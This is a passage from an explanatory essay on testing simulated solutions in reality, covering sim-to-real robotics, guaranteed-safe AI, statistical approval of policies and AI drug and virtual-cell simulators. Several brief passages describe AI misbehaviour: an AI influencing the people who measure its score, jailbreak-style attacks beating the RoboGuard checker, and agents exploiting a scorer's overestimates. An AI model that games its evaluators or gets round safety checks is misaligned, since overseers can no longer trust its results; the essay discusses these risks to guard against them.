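To find γ, the researchers sample many states and commands, run both descriptions from each, and fit a function that is at least as large as every difference they see. If the difference can change by at most L per unit of distance, and every state is within ε of a sample, adding Lε to the fitted function also covers the states between samples. The researchers then design a controller that works for every outcome within γ of the equations' prediction. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network to represent γ, so the researchers don't have to guess its shape in advance.

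An earlier version of the method ignored the simulator's randomness, and the robot hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. With the new gap function, it hit none. The paper reports a 95.95% guarantee that the robot's average path reaches the target and avoids the obstacles, but the guarantee doesn't cover every individual path.

All of this certifies the simple equations against Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. The researchers assume that Gazebo is close to reality and leave measurements on real robots to future work. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the real robot may slide into a wall even though the proof is correct.

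People could do the same calculation with real measurements, which seems practical for a small robot but isn't for patients. The simulator ran each combination of state and command 1,000 times, and doctors can't put a patient into thousands of chosen states and try every dose in each. The limit L is another weakness because it excludes sudden changes. If a severe reaction begins at a dose between two samples, an estimate of L from those samples would not reveal it.

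### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees of this general kind for powerful AI. Its lead author is David Dalrymple, the davidad whose strict rule would limit what an AI may learn. A guaranteed safe AI comes with a simulation of its environment (the "world model"), a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a property people want the system to have, such as never raising a patient's drug level above 20. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model" or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to do so in that model.

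A patient can therefore die even though the guarantee is correct. Suppose the simulation covers patients who clear the drug from between 5 and 15 litres of blood per hour, and the verifier proves that a dosing policy is safe throughout that range. The proof does not cover a patient with failing kidneys who clears only 2 litres. Li and colleagues write that the guarantees of formal methods in general are precise but hold only relative to a specification and a description of the system.

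The paper proposes making the simulation deliberately pessimistic. The simulation should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow more possibilities than reality contains. For example, a proof that covers every clearance rate from 1 to 30 litres includes patients with failing kidneys. The simulation can leave out details that don't affect the specification, such as the patient's opinions when the proof is about keeping the drug level below 20.

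This works well for quantities whose limits people know, but fewer solutions pass. A dose low enough to be safe for a patient who clears 1 litre of blood per hour may do nothing for one who clears 30 litres per hour. The verifier can then approve only a policy that takes measurements and adjusts the dose, or no policy at all. Pessimism about known quantities also doesn't cover an unknown mechanism. Builders could add a general disturbance to stand in for one, as the gap function does, but they would have to guess its maximum size, and the guarantee would depend on that guess.

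The specification can be wrong too. Li and colleagues cite a test in which the now very old GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. A planner could solve 94.4% of its translations, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original. Newer systems should do much better, though experts also make such mistakes, as they did in the first Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In work on industrial controllers, programs containing deliberate sabotage would have satisfied the most obvious safety property for a valve.

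A proof still has some value when the simulation is imperfect. If the policy later fails, people know the fault is in the simulation, the specification or the equipment, and don't have to search the policy for a case it handles badly. They can also read the proof's assumptions before a trial and measure the doubtful ones.

The existing systems are far from a guarantee for a powerful AI. RoboGuard translates safety rules into formal logic and checks a robot's plans against them. In its developers' tests, this reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out under attack from over 92% to below 3%. In a later test with different attacks, one kind succeeded 94% of the time. Li and colleagues think the most practical requirements to enforce are small and stable, such as a speed limit or a boundary that a robot may not cross. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*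 (2026) argues that future AI agents should learn simulations that have a measurable error and that a verifier can analyse. It cites early results for parts of this, but presents the combination as a vision.

### Signs that the simulation is too inaccurate

People often can't measure the performance gap before a real trial, but they can look for signs that it is large.

A solution may spend much of its time in simulated situations for which the builders had no observations. To check for this, people can mark each situation as observed or guessed, then see how much of the solution's score depends on the guesses. In the desk-lamp simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 dealt with unobserved businesses more often than GPT-6.1 Sol did, so its scores are less trustworthy even though the simulator was the same. Li and colleagues describe a robot benchmark that shows how large the effect can be. When AI agents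 could rehearse the test tasks, their practice scores predicted their final scores to within 5 points. When the test included new disturbances, the final scores were 19 points lower on one set of tasks and 41 points lower on another.

A small change that reverses the result is also a bad sign. Suppose treatment A beats treatment B when the liver clears 10 litres per hour, but loses when it clears 9. If doctors can measure clearance only to within 20%, the simulation hasn't shown which treatment is better. Real results can be just as sensitive. In one robotics laboratory that Li and colleagues mention, a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After people reorganised the room, it failed in all 8 trials from the same starting positions. Something that nobody had recorded about the room mattered, and a simulation without it couldn't have predicted the change.

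Disagreement between independent simulators is another sign of inaccuracy, which a team using only one simulator would miss. *SimFoundry* also tested its robot policies in a competing simulator, *PolaRiS* (2025), where the correlation with real results was below about 0.32, more than 0.59 lower than in its own simulator. *PolaRiS* normally gives each policy some extra training on simulated data before the test, which improves the correlation, and reports that it ranks policies accurately in six environments of its own.

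Errors that accumulate over time are easiest to find with old records. People can start the simulation from a real patient's condition on the first day, give the simulated patient the same treatment and see how long the predicted tumour size stays close to the measured one. If the two diverge after 20 days, the simulation is a poor guide to a 90-day treatment, unless doctors will measure the tumour along the way and adjust. Learned simulators can drift in less obvious ways. Ahmed and Khalil found that their language model, which kept notes on what had happened in the city, sometimes treated its own earlier inventions as facts.

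Finally, a solution may work only because the simulated people don't react as real ones would. Aljalbout and colleagues write that robot simulators usually represent people as simple agents with fixed movement patterns and basic responses, and that a policy could exploit this. A simulated patient might take a nauseating pill every morning for six months because no rule lets the patient stop. To find such problems, people can list everything the solution needs patients, doctors or officials to do, and ask who would have a reason to do something else. They can then add those reactions to the simulation and test the same solution again. If the pill cures 80% of patients when they all take every dose, but only 30% when a realistic number skip some, the simulation needs better data on patients' behaviour before it needs more accurate chemistry.

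## Testing the solution in the real world

All the checks so far compare a solution with a simulation, or the simulation with existing records. A new solution may lead to situations that no record covers, so eventually somebody has to try it in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy that succeeds in simulation because of the simulator's errors can endanger the robot and anyone nearby. Trials should therefore begin where errors in the simulation would lead to the least damage, and people should extend them only after real results have matched the predictions.

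### From single parts to wider use

Suppose an AI uses a simulation of a town's water network to find a way to run the pumps at lower pressure, so that old pipes leak less. Engineers can start by testing the parts the solution relies on. They can time how fast a valve closes, check the pressure sensors, and measure how much less a length of old pipe leaks at lower pressure.

*SimVerity* (2026) describes such a test for smart homes. The researchers fixed their predictions of which simulated successes would carry over before they saw the results. They tested commands in real home-automation software connected to virtual devices, and also with real lights and contact sensors, while an independent camera recorded what happened. If they couldn't show that the camera's evidence was reliable, they reported the test as ineligible. The virtual devices help locate faults, because if a command fails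 with a virtual lamp, the bulb can't be the cause.

Parts that work separately can still fail together. A fast valve may be harmless until a pump stops at the same moment and a pressure wave runs through the pipes. The next trial should therefore combine the parts but stay small and reversible, such as one district for one night, with the old controller ready to take over. It also has to test whatever the engineers are unsure about, so a night when nobody uses any water would teach them almost nothing. *Physical AI* notes that, similarly, a robot can hold a fixed pose successfully while learning almost nothing about how its joints affect one another.

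Before the trial, the engineers write down the pressure they expect and the reading at which they will stop. Say the pressure is now 5 bar, the full plan would lower it to 3, and upstairs taps fail below 2. In the first trial they aim for 4. A reading of 3.5 would harm nobody, but the pressure would have fallen by 1.5 bar instead of the predicted 1. If the full plan overshot by the same proportion, the pressure would fall by 3 bar, to 2. The engineers should therefore stop at 3.5, or a little above it in case the error grows faster than the change in pressure.

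They should also stop if the result is much better than predicted. If the simulation predicted that leaks would fall by 20% and they fall by 40%, the simulation has left something out, and the omission may do harm at the next stage. Setting these limits in advance helps because people can easily find a reason to carry on after a harmless surprise.

Fusion researchers made a prediction of this sort for TCV, a Swiss machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. To end a run, operators have to reduce the current in the plasma without losing control of it. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers raised the current from 140 to 170 kiloamps, in conditions for which they had no data on ending a run. They predicted beforehand how the important quantities would change, and both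 attempts ended successfully. Judged only as pass or fail, two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. But predicting the course of several quantities by luck is much harder than passing twice by luck, so numerical predictions make a short series of trials more informative.

#### When to stop counting

In a longer series of trials, people will want to look at the results as they arrive. An ordinary significance test set to a 5% error rate has that rate only if they look once. If they look ten times and stop at the first favourable result, the error rate rises to about 19%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) demonstrates this problem in a common test for comparing robot policies, and proposes another test whose error rate does not rise when people check repeatedly.

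*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) sets upper and lower thresholds, before testing, for the probability that a controller is reliable enough. The tester updates this probability after each trial, approves the controller if it reaches the upper threshold, and rejects the controller if it falls to the lower one. The paper applies this rule to simulated landings, but it would also work for real trials. For example, a tester who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, and wants to be 95% sure the true rate is above 90%, can approve a controller after 28 successes in a row.

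People can learn almost nothing about rare harm from twenty-eight trials. As with tests on simulated versions, it takes about 30,000 users to be fairly sure of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one in 10,000. Wider use is therefore also a trial, so people should expand it in steps and keep some districts on the old system for comparison. They also have to keep monitoring after the last step, because equipment wears out and its behaviour gradually changes.

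A policy can also act cautiously when first released and take more risk as it gets a better estimate of what kind of environment it is in, as *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proposes. This suits cases where reality resembles one of the simulated versions. If reality contains something that none of them did, the policy might settle on the nearest version and take more risk too soon.

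### Three ways to use the results

When a trial goes wrong, people can correct the simulation and solve the problem again, change the range of simulated versions, or adapt the solution itself.

#### Correcting the simulation

*SimEX* (2026) automates Mennen's second loop for robots. After a few real runs, a coding AI compares the recordings with the simulation and, if necessary, changes the simulator until a replay reproduces the relevant behaviour. It then writes several possible fixes for the robot's programs and tests them in the replay and on other simulated tasks, to see whether any of them works for more than the original failure.

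The AI itself judges whether the replay is close enough, and a replay can match for the wrong reason. Low pressure in one street could come from a hidden leak or a half-closed valve. Simulating either one would reproduce the reading, but they need different repairs. The engineers need a second measurement that distinguishes them, such as the flow into the street. They should also hold back some of the real data when they correct the simulator, because a simulator will usually match the data used to adjust it.

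A correction may need little data. In Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment, where only two numbers were unknown, five measured runs gave about 80% of the improvement that fifty did, and ten gave nearly all of it. With half the sensor noise, about five runs were enough, and with twice the noise it took closer to fifty.

Sometimes the simulator and the real world differ mainly in the policy's inputs and in how the machine responds to its commands. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved a driving policy from a simulator to a full-size Ford van. The policy had learned from perfect overhead maps, which a real van doesn't have, so the researchers converted the camera's images into similar maps. They also translated the policy's outputs into commands for the van. Calibration took about 30 minutes and used no real driving data. The van then followed another car, avoided obstacles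 and handled stop signs. The researchers call this a proof of concept.

#### Changing the range of simulated versions

If people can't find the right values for the simulation, they can use real trials to choose a better range. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues developed an early method for this, Bayesian domain randomisation, in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020). In one of their tasks, a robot arm had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The program picks an average and a spread for properties such as the string's length and the ball's mass, trains a policy on simulations drawn from that range, and tries the policy on the real robot. It does this for about five to ten ranges, then estimates how the real score depends on the range and uses the estimate to choose the next one. It stops when a policy does well enough or it reaches the maximum number of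 rounds. The comparison with other methods used 700 real runs in total.

The method doesn't try to make the simulation match reality, so it may settle on the wrong string length because policies trained with that length happen to work. An earlier method, SimOpt (2019), instead adjusts the range until simulated runs resemble real ones, and it needs no real-world score, according to He and Xu. More recent work uses even less data. In *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025), a robot handles a flexible, string-like object once. From that run, the program infers which physical properties are likely, then trains a new policy on simulations with those properties.

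This difference would matter a great deal if the trials were on people, because Bayesian domain randomisation tries a newly trained policy in reality in every round, and most of those policies will be worse than the final one. Methods that match simulated behaviour to real behaviour can learn from any informative run, including one with a policy that people already trust. Choosing a policy by its real score also reintroduces the overestimate that comes from selecting the highest scorer, so the chosen policy needs fresh trials.

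#### Adapting the solution

A policy can also continue to learn in the real world, but this can make the robot lose the skill it learned in simulation. A robot that learns by trial and error often has two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how good they are. After training in simulation, the estimates are wrong for some real actions. The first network shifts towards actions that the second overrates, which takes the robot into less familiar situations, where the estimates are even worse. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) calls this a downward spiral.

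In more than 100 real training runs on three robots, the researchers found ways to prevent this. They updated the estimates 20 times for every change to the policy, and made each change smaller. They also kept data from earlier training or, when that wasn't available, recorded 5 to 20 attempts before changing anything. When they updated the estimates and the policy at the same rate, none of the three robots improved. With slower policy changes, a robot arm that had often failed to grasp a cube succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including resets.

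Human demonstrations are another source of real data. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a cheap robot arm to move a chess king between two named squares. Some policies first learned from 10,000 simulated demonstrations, and all then learned from real moves a person made by remote control. Each policy made 25 real attempts. The ranges for 256 demonstrations cover different lengths of training.

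| Real demonstrations | Successes with simulated practice | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| 128 | 18 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| 256 | 14 to 17 of 25 | 5 to 10 of 25 |

The real demonstrations totaled about half an hour of motion. With 128 of them, the benefit of simulated practice is far too large to be due to chance. However, the results don't show that 128 demonstrations are better than 256. Eighteen successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 52% to 86%, and the researchers trained each policy only once.

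Direct adaptation has two drawbacks for Armstrong's proposal. It changes the policy, so people have to examine it again. It also rewards success in the real world, as does the search in Bayesian domain randomisation, so the goal no longer concerns only the simulation. This hardly matters for a program that tunes the length of a string, but for an AI that can influence the people who measure its score, it restores the risk that Armstrong designed the sealed room to remove. If people instead correct the simulation and start a new run, the AI's goal still concerns only the simulation, provided that the AI doesn't care about later runs.

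### Approving a policy before it acts

Even a small trial lets an untested policy act on the real world. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a method, Dejavu, that sometimes avoids this by judging a new policy from records of a baseline policy that already runs the real system safely. People train the new policy in simulation to replace the baseline, and it doesn't act on the real system until it has passed this test. A policy counts as safe if the average total harm per run, by whatever measure is chosen, is within a fixed limit.

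The records of the baseline are informative because both policies choose partly at random. Suppose the baseline opens a valve slowly 80% of the time and quickly 20% of the time, while the candidate would do so 60% and 40% of the time. Each slow opening in the records then gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each quick one a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. If slow openings do 0.1 units of damage on average and quick ones 0.3, the baseline's average damage is 0.14. The weighted average is

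0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.18,

which is the damage the candidate would do. In a run with many steps, the method multiplies the weights of all the steps so far.

#### A bet against the candidate being unsafe

The average might look low by luck, so the test also needs a margin for chance. Tangri and Calliess get it from a betting argument. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new record that the weighted cost will be below the limit. After a record with cost Y, the gambler's money is multiplied by

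1 + λ(m − Y),

where m is the limit, λ is the size of the bet, and the costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 1/α units is at most α. With α = 0.05, the test approves the candidate when the gambler has 20 units. The word "ever" is what allows people to check after every batch of records without raising the error rate.

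A system that updates for years will run many such tests, and their small error rates add up. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total among them. In the simplest version, the first test gets half, the next a sixth, the next a twelfth, and so on, in shares that add up to 1. Dejavu improves on this by letting a test that approves a policy hand its share on to later tests. If α is now the total and α₀ is the chance that the original baseline was unsafe, then

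P(any policy ever put into use is unsafe) ≤ α₀ + α.

The experiments used 0.025 and 0.075, so the chance is at most 10%, however many updates follow and however inaccurate the simulator is. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The cost at each step has a known maximum.
- The product of the weights never exceeds a known limit. In particular, the baseline must sometimes do everything that the candidate might do.
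- Nobody trains or chooses the candidate using real data or test results from the current baseline.
- The original baseline is safe, or has passed a test itself.
- The runs are independent, and the real system stays the same.

Under the last assumption, "lifetime" covers any number of updates but not a changing world. The baseline must also sometimes do whatever the candidate might do, which excludes much of what Armstrong hopes for. If doctors have never given a drug, their records can't show what it does. Dejavu is better suited to gradual improvements, such as a new way of running the same pumps. Engineers who want to correct the simulation as well would need other data, such as records from an earlier baseline.

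#### Why optimism costs data and pessimism doesn't

The test uses only real records, so an inaccurate simulator can't invalidate the guarantee, though it can make the test take longer. The number of records the test needs depends on the candidate's *slack*, the distance between its real cost and the limit. When most of the uncertainty comes from random variation, halving the slack about quadruples this number.

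Training tends to push a policy up to whatever limit people set, since extra caution usually reduces performance. Suppose the real limit is 5, and people set a limit of 4 in the simulation. If the simulator is accurate, the policy also reaches 4 in the real world, which leaves a slack of 1 below the real limit. If the simulator is optimistic and the real figure is 4.5, the slack is 0.5 and the test needs about four times as much data. If the real figure is above 5, the policy is unsafe, and more data won't help it pass. If the simulator is pessimistic, the real figure might be 3.5, which leaves a slack of 1.5, and the test needs less than half as much data as with an accurate simulator. As before, though, a pessimistic simulator may produce a policy that is too cautious.

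#### The experiments

Tangri and Calliess tried Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and a walker crossing a slippery lake. Each "real" system was a second simulation, and they deliberately made the training simulation too optimistic. On the lake, for example, a setting for successful movement was 50% in training and 30% to 40% in the "real" version.

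Over 20 repetitions of each task, Dejavu stayed within its guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older test based on the same kind of records was safe but allowed almost no improvement. A method that trains on varied simulations and penalises disagreement among them was also safe, but the researchers had to tune its penalty for each task. A policy that learned directly in the "real" system earned the most reward but frequently broke the limit.

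These results required a lot of data. On the running task, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million "real" steps, or roughly 9,600 runs of 1,000 steps. A pump controller could produce that many records, but few hospitals could. The assumption about the weights only partly held. The program capped their product at about 2.7, and on the running task the cap removed about 20% of the total weight on average. A cap can only make a candidate look safer than it is, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover those runs, although the measured costs were acceptable.

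### Problems that allow no safe trial

Engineers can raise the pressure again in an hour, but some changes only look reversible. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, switched its supply to river water without adding the chemicals that limit corrosion, and the water damaged the protective layer inside old lead pipes. The city switched back after 18 months, but the layer took time to recover, and people had already drunk water containing lead. Armstrong's flu virus spreads by itself, so people could study infected cells in a sealed laboratory, but the first full trial would be the release.

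Other harms appear too late for a trial to catch. People can look for early signs that the simulation predicts, such as a change in certain cells after three months, but only for mechanisms that the simulation contains. Dejavu's guarantee would be little help with late harms. In the experiments, each step's cost counted for 1% less than the previous step's. If a step were a day, a death after four years would count for less than a millionth of a death on the first day. People could choose a slower discount, but they would then need longer records and usually more of them.

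A solution can also change the system it acts on, so a small trial may succeed only because it is small. A navigation app that sends 100 drivers down a side street may save each of them ten minutes, but 10,000 drivers would block the street. For such problems, a trial in one whole town is more informative than a trial with 1% of the drivers in every town, because it puts enough drivers on the same streets to reveal the side effects.

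#### Choosing something weaker, using it narrowly or not using it

People can choose a less beneficial solution that they can test. Suppose a virus that spreads immunity is worth 100 units if the simulation is right, but does 10,000 units of harm if it has a fatal effect that the simulation lacks. A vaccine that doctors can test and withdraw is worth 60. The virus is the better choice only if the chance of a fatal effect is below about 0.4%. People can't establish that the chance is that low by running the simulation more times, because an effect missing from the simulation is missing from every run.

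If no weaker solution exists, people can limit where or when they use the strong one. When harm may be delayed, they can treat a small group five years before everyone else, so that any harm that appears in the fourth year affects only that group. They might release a virus only on an isolated island, or build in a gene that stops it after ten infections. But a limit protects people only if it works even when the simulation is wrong. If the simulated virus never mutates, the gene will work in every simulation but may fail in the real world, where the virus can mutate.

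Not using the solution is best when waiting does little harm or when the worst outcome of using it is much worse than the problem. But people continue to die of flu while others look for something safer.

#### Whether a simulation is better than nothing

The best argument for relying on a simulation here is that people have to decide anyway. If they reject it, they will use intuition and analogy. The assumptions behind these are harder to inspect, and nobody can change one and rerun the reasoning. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. No small trial could have settled the question. They calculated, correctly, that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it.

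A precise number can lead people to do something they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. American weapons designers, who knew their field as well as anyone, expected Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, largely because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, which they assumed would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

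The physicists also handled uncertainty differently in the two calculations. To rule out a burning atmosphere, they chose unfavourable values where they were unsure and found that the fire would still die out. Their figure for the bomb's yield was a best estimate, which an omission could make too high or too low. A simulation supports an untested action much better when the action stays safe under pessimistic assumptions, with a margin to spare, than when it is safe only under the most likely ones. The margin still has to cover mechanisms that nobody has thought of, and for the atmosphere the conservation of energy limited what those could do. There is no comparable limit in biology on what a self-spreading virus might do, so the case for releasing one on simulated evidence alone is very weak.

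## A worked case: a cancer treatment designed in simulation

A team that wanted to try Armstrong's procedure on cancer today would have to give the AI separate programs for the steps of a treatment, rather than a whole simulated patient. A drug molecule has to bind to a target, usually a protein that the tumour needs. Enough cancer cells then have to die or stop dividing for the tumour to shrink and stay small, without serious harm to the patient. The programs are best at predicting binding, and a laboratory can check those predictions within weeks.

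### Whether the molecule binds

The team needs to know where on the protein a molecule sits and how tightly it binds. Neural networks now predict the position well for familiar proteins. In a standard test, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of its true position in 80.5% of cases. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, this rose to 93.2% when researchers specified the pocket where the molecule binds. An older physics-based program reaches about 60% with the pocket specified.

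A good score doesn't show whether a network has learned why the molecule fits. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* by disrupting the pocket where the molecule binds. They started with CDK2, a protein involved in cell division that binds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule. They replaced every amino acid that touches ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. All four networks they tested still put ATP in the same pocket. When they packed the pocket with bulky amino acids, two of the networks still left ATP entirely inside. They then disrupted the pockets of 285 protein complexes, and AlphaFold 3 still put the molecule in the same position in more than half of the cases it had originally got right.

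This matters for cancer because some tumours become resistant by mutating the pocket that a drug binds to. A simulation that ignores such mutations would show the drug working long after it had stopped working in real patients.

Predictions of how tightly a molecule binds are less accurate. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports results for Boltz-2, a network that predicts both a molecule's position and its binding strength. Given one molecule that binds and one that doesn't, Boltz-2 gives the binder the better score about 75% of the time. Docking, which fits molecules into a pocket using approximate physics, does so 58% to 65% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time.

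Even 75% is useful when there are many molecules to choose from. Suppose one molecule in 1,000 binds, and the scores of binders and non-binders follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then about 1.6% of the molecules in the top-scoring thousandth will bind, 16 times the rate in a random sample.

But Boltz-2 also barely responds to mutations in the binding site, and it fails on molecular glues, drugs that work by sticking two proteins together. For four of six protein targets, its predictions for glues were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the reference values. However, Xi Chen found a molecule whose measurements for two proteins had been swapped in a public database. Boltz-2's training data contained the error, but its predictions didn't repeat it, which Chen takes as a sign that the model has learned some physics.

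*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) reports that AI agents already search for drugs with Boltz-2's score as one of their main objectives. The researchers compared Boltz-2's predictions with those of a second program, which works from the molecules alone. The two agreed for only one of four targets, a protein whose known binders resemble molecules in the public database of structures. For the other three, at least one program must often be wrong, and an agent that maximises either program's score will tend to find the molecules that program most overrates.

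### The shortlist of 1,000

Armstrong expected that at least one of an AI's top 1,000 candidate drugs would probably bind in reality, and that if none did, people would learn that the simulation of binding was very bad. If each molecule has an independent 0.5% chance of binding, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

If there is also a 20% chance that the simulation gets the binding site wrong and every candidate on the list fails, the chance of finding a binder falls to about 79%, and a longer list can raise it to at most 80%.

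Real screens show how often every molecule on a list fails. The largest collection comes from Atomwise, a company that sells this kind of screening. *AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (Wallach, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) describes using the company's neural network to choose molecules for 296 targets proposed by academic laboratories, which tested about 85 molecules per target. It also covers 22 of the company's own targets, with about 440 molecules per target.

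The CACHE contests give independent evidence, because the organisers buy and test the molecules that competing teams choose. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 23 teams looked for molecules that bind a coronavirus protein.

The table compares the number of lists without a single hit with the number to expect if every molecule had the same independent chance.

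| Screen | Molecules per list | Average hit rate | Empty lists expected | Empty lists found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomwise, academic targets | 85 | 5.5% | 2 of 296 | 81 of 296 |
| Atomwise, own targets | 440 | 6.7% | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| CACHE #3 | 76 | 1.6% | 7 of 23 | 14 of 23 |

The measured hit rates are higher than the 0.5% in the example, but the failures are far from independent. Whole lists of candidates failed together, both in the Atomwise screens, which used one method on different targets, and in CACHE, which tested different methods on a single target.

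The success rate of a list of 1,000 molecules depends on why the 81 academic lists contained no hits. If those projects could never have found anything, a list of 1,000 would succeed for about 73% of targets. If they only had low hit rates, many would find a hit with a longer list, and the success rate would be about 93%, assuming hit rates follow a gamma distribution with the same average and the same share of lists without hits. Both figures are optimistic because they assume the thousandth molecule is as promising as the first 85.

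A misdescribed site is only one possible cause. Some proteins have no good pocket, and some laboratory tests may have been unable to detect binding. Wallach and colleagues also found nearly the same hit rate with structures inferred from a protein's relatives (5.1%) as with crystal structures (5.6%), so ordinary imprecision in the structure doesn't seem to be the main problem.

#### What counts as a hit

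The first test in CACHE #3 flagged 302 (17%) of the 1,739 molecules as possible binders. After further tests, 28 remained. In 49 of the academic Atomwise projects, researchers repeated the test at several doses and confirmed about half of the original hits, with at least one hit confirmed in 84% of these projects. If these 49 projects are typical, 85 molecules gave a confirmed hit for about 61% of targets, not 73%.

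Small tests also give unreliable hit rates. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares two screens against an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The first docked 99 million molecules, and chemists tested 44. Five worked, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%. The second docked 1.7 billion, chemists tested 1,521, and the hit rate about doubled. Samples drawn from those 1,521 gave stable hit rates only when they contained at least several hundred molecules.

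In that screen, molecules with better docking scores were more likely to work, so searching harder was worthwhile. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a method that finds molecules with good docking scores among 13.2 billion without docking them all, but laboratory hit rates were substantially higher when the search stopped early. The researchers suggest that the molecules it finds first belong to large families that hold more promise.

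The confirmed hits may also be less novel than the lists of candidates they came from. The goal of CACHE #3 was to find new kinds of molecule, and most of the 1,739 candidates were unlike the published binders. But 27 of the 28 confirmed hits shared a ring structure with known binders, and that structure resembles part of the protein's natural partner. Either the catalogue contained few real alternatives or none of the 23 methods could identify them.

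A hit still needs much more work before it can become a drug. In the academic Atomwise projects, the median confirmed hit worked at a concentration of 15.4 micromolar, roughly a thousand times what chemists want from a finished drug. Chemists can often improve a weak binder by making variants of it. Yet only 1% of the 156 drug candidates in a survey that Wallach and colleagues cite had started from a virtual screen.

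### Whether the cell responds

Many drugs block a protein, and biologists can imitate this by turning down the gene that makes the protein. They then measure how the activity of the cell's other genes changes. A *virtual cell* is usually a simulator trained on data from such experiments.

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a contest to predict these changes in six human cell lines. Competitors see the undisturbed cells and a list of genes to turn down, but no examples of how those cells respond. Cancer researchers need similar predictions, since many diseased cells don't grow in a dish as they do in the body, and nobody can experiment on them directly.

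A score of 0 means a prediction is no better than giving every gene the same average response, and a score of 1 means it is as good as repeating the experiment. The median score on the public leaderboard was 0.071. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the problem for 34 days. They scored 0.22 in the final test and placed 102nd of 807 teams.

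The organisers allowed only two scored attempts a day, so the agents built their own imitation of the official test. Its first version gave scores about three times too high. The agents rebuilt it whenever its scores disagreed with an official result, and the correlation between its scores and the official ones rose from 0.24 to about 0.8. This is a version of Mennen's second loop.

Complex neural networks have had trouble beating very simple methods. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven networks on cells in which biologists had turned up two genes at once. Adding the two genes' separate effects predicted the result with less error than any of the networks did. Sometimes the combined effect is more or less than the sum, and the networks were no better at identifying those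 cases than a method that always predicts no change. Cancer researchers care about those cases because they often want two drugs that do more together than the sum of their separate effects.

Later comparisons are more mixed, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as open. The answer depends partly on the measure. In *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two methods correctly predicted whether a new compound would raise or lower a gene's activity about 81% of the time, but the changes they predicted were less than 30% of the real size. A third method got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. A team that used either of the first two methods to choose a dose could easily choose far too high a dose.

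In the 2025 contest, some competitors found that they could multiply their scores by transforming the data, for example by increasing its variance. According to *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (2025), transformed random data sometimes scored higher than the best predictors. The organisers now combine six measures. But even a perfect score would only mean that people can predict gene activity, and they would still have to work out whether the cell dies.

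### Whether the tumour shrinks and the patient survives

A drug can kill nearly every cancer cell and still fail. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, of which one in a million resists the drug. Treatment leaves 1,000 cells, which need about 20 doublings to grow back to a billion. If they double every 30 days, the tumour returns in about 600 days. If one cell in a thousand resists, a million cells survive and the tumour returns in about 300 days. Both tumours could disappear from a scan after treatment. A simulation that predicts the shrinkage correctly may therefore be wrong by months about survival, because survival depends on the fraction of resistant cells, which the scan doesn't measure.

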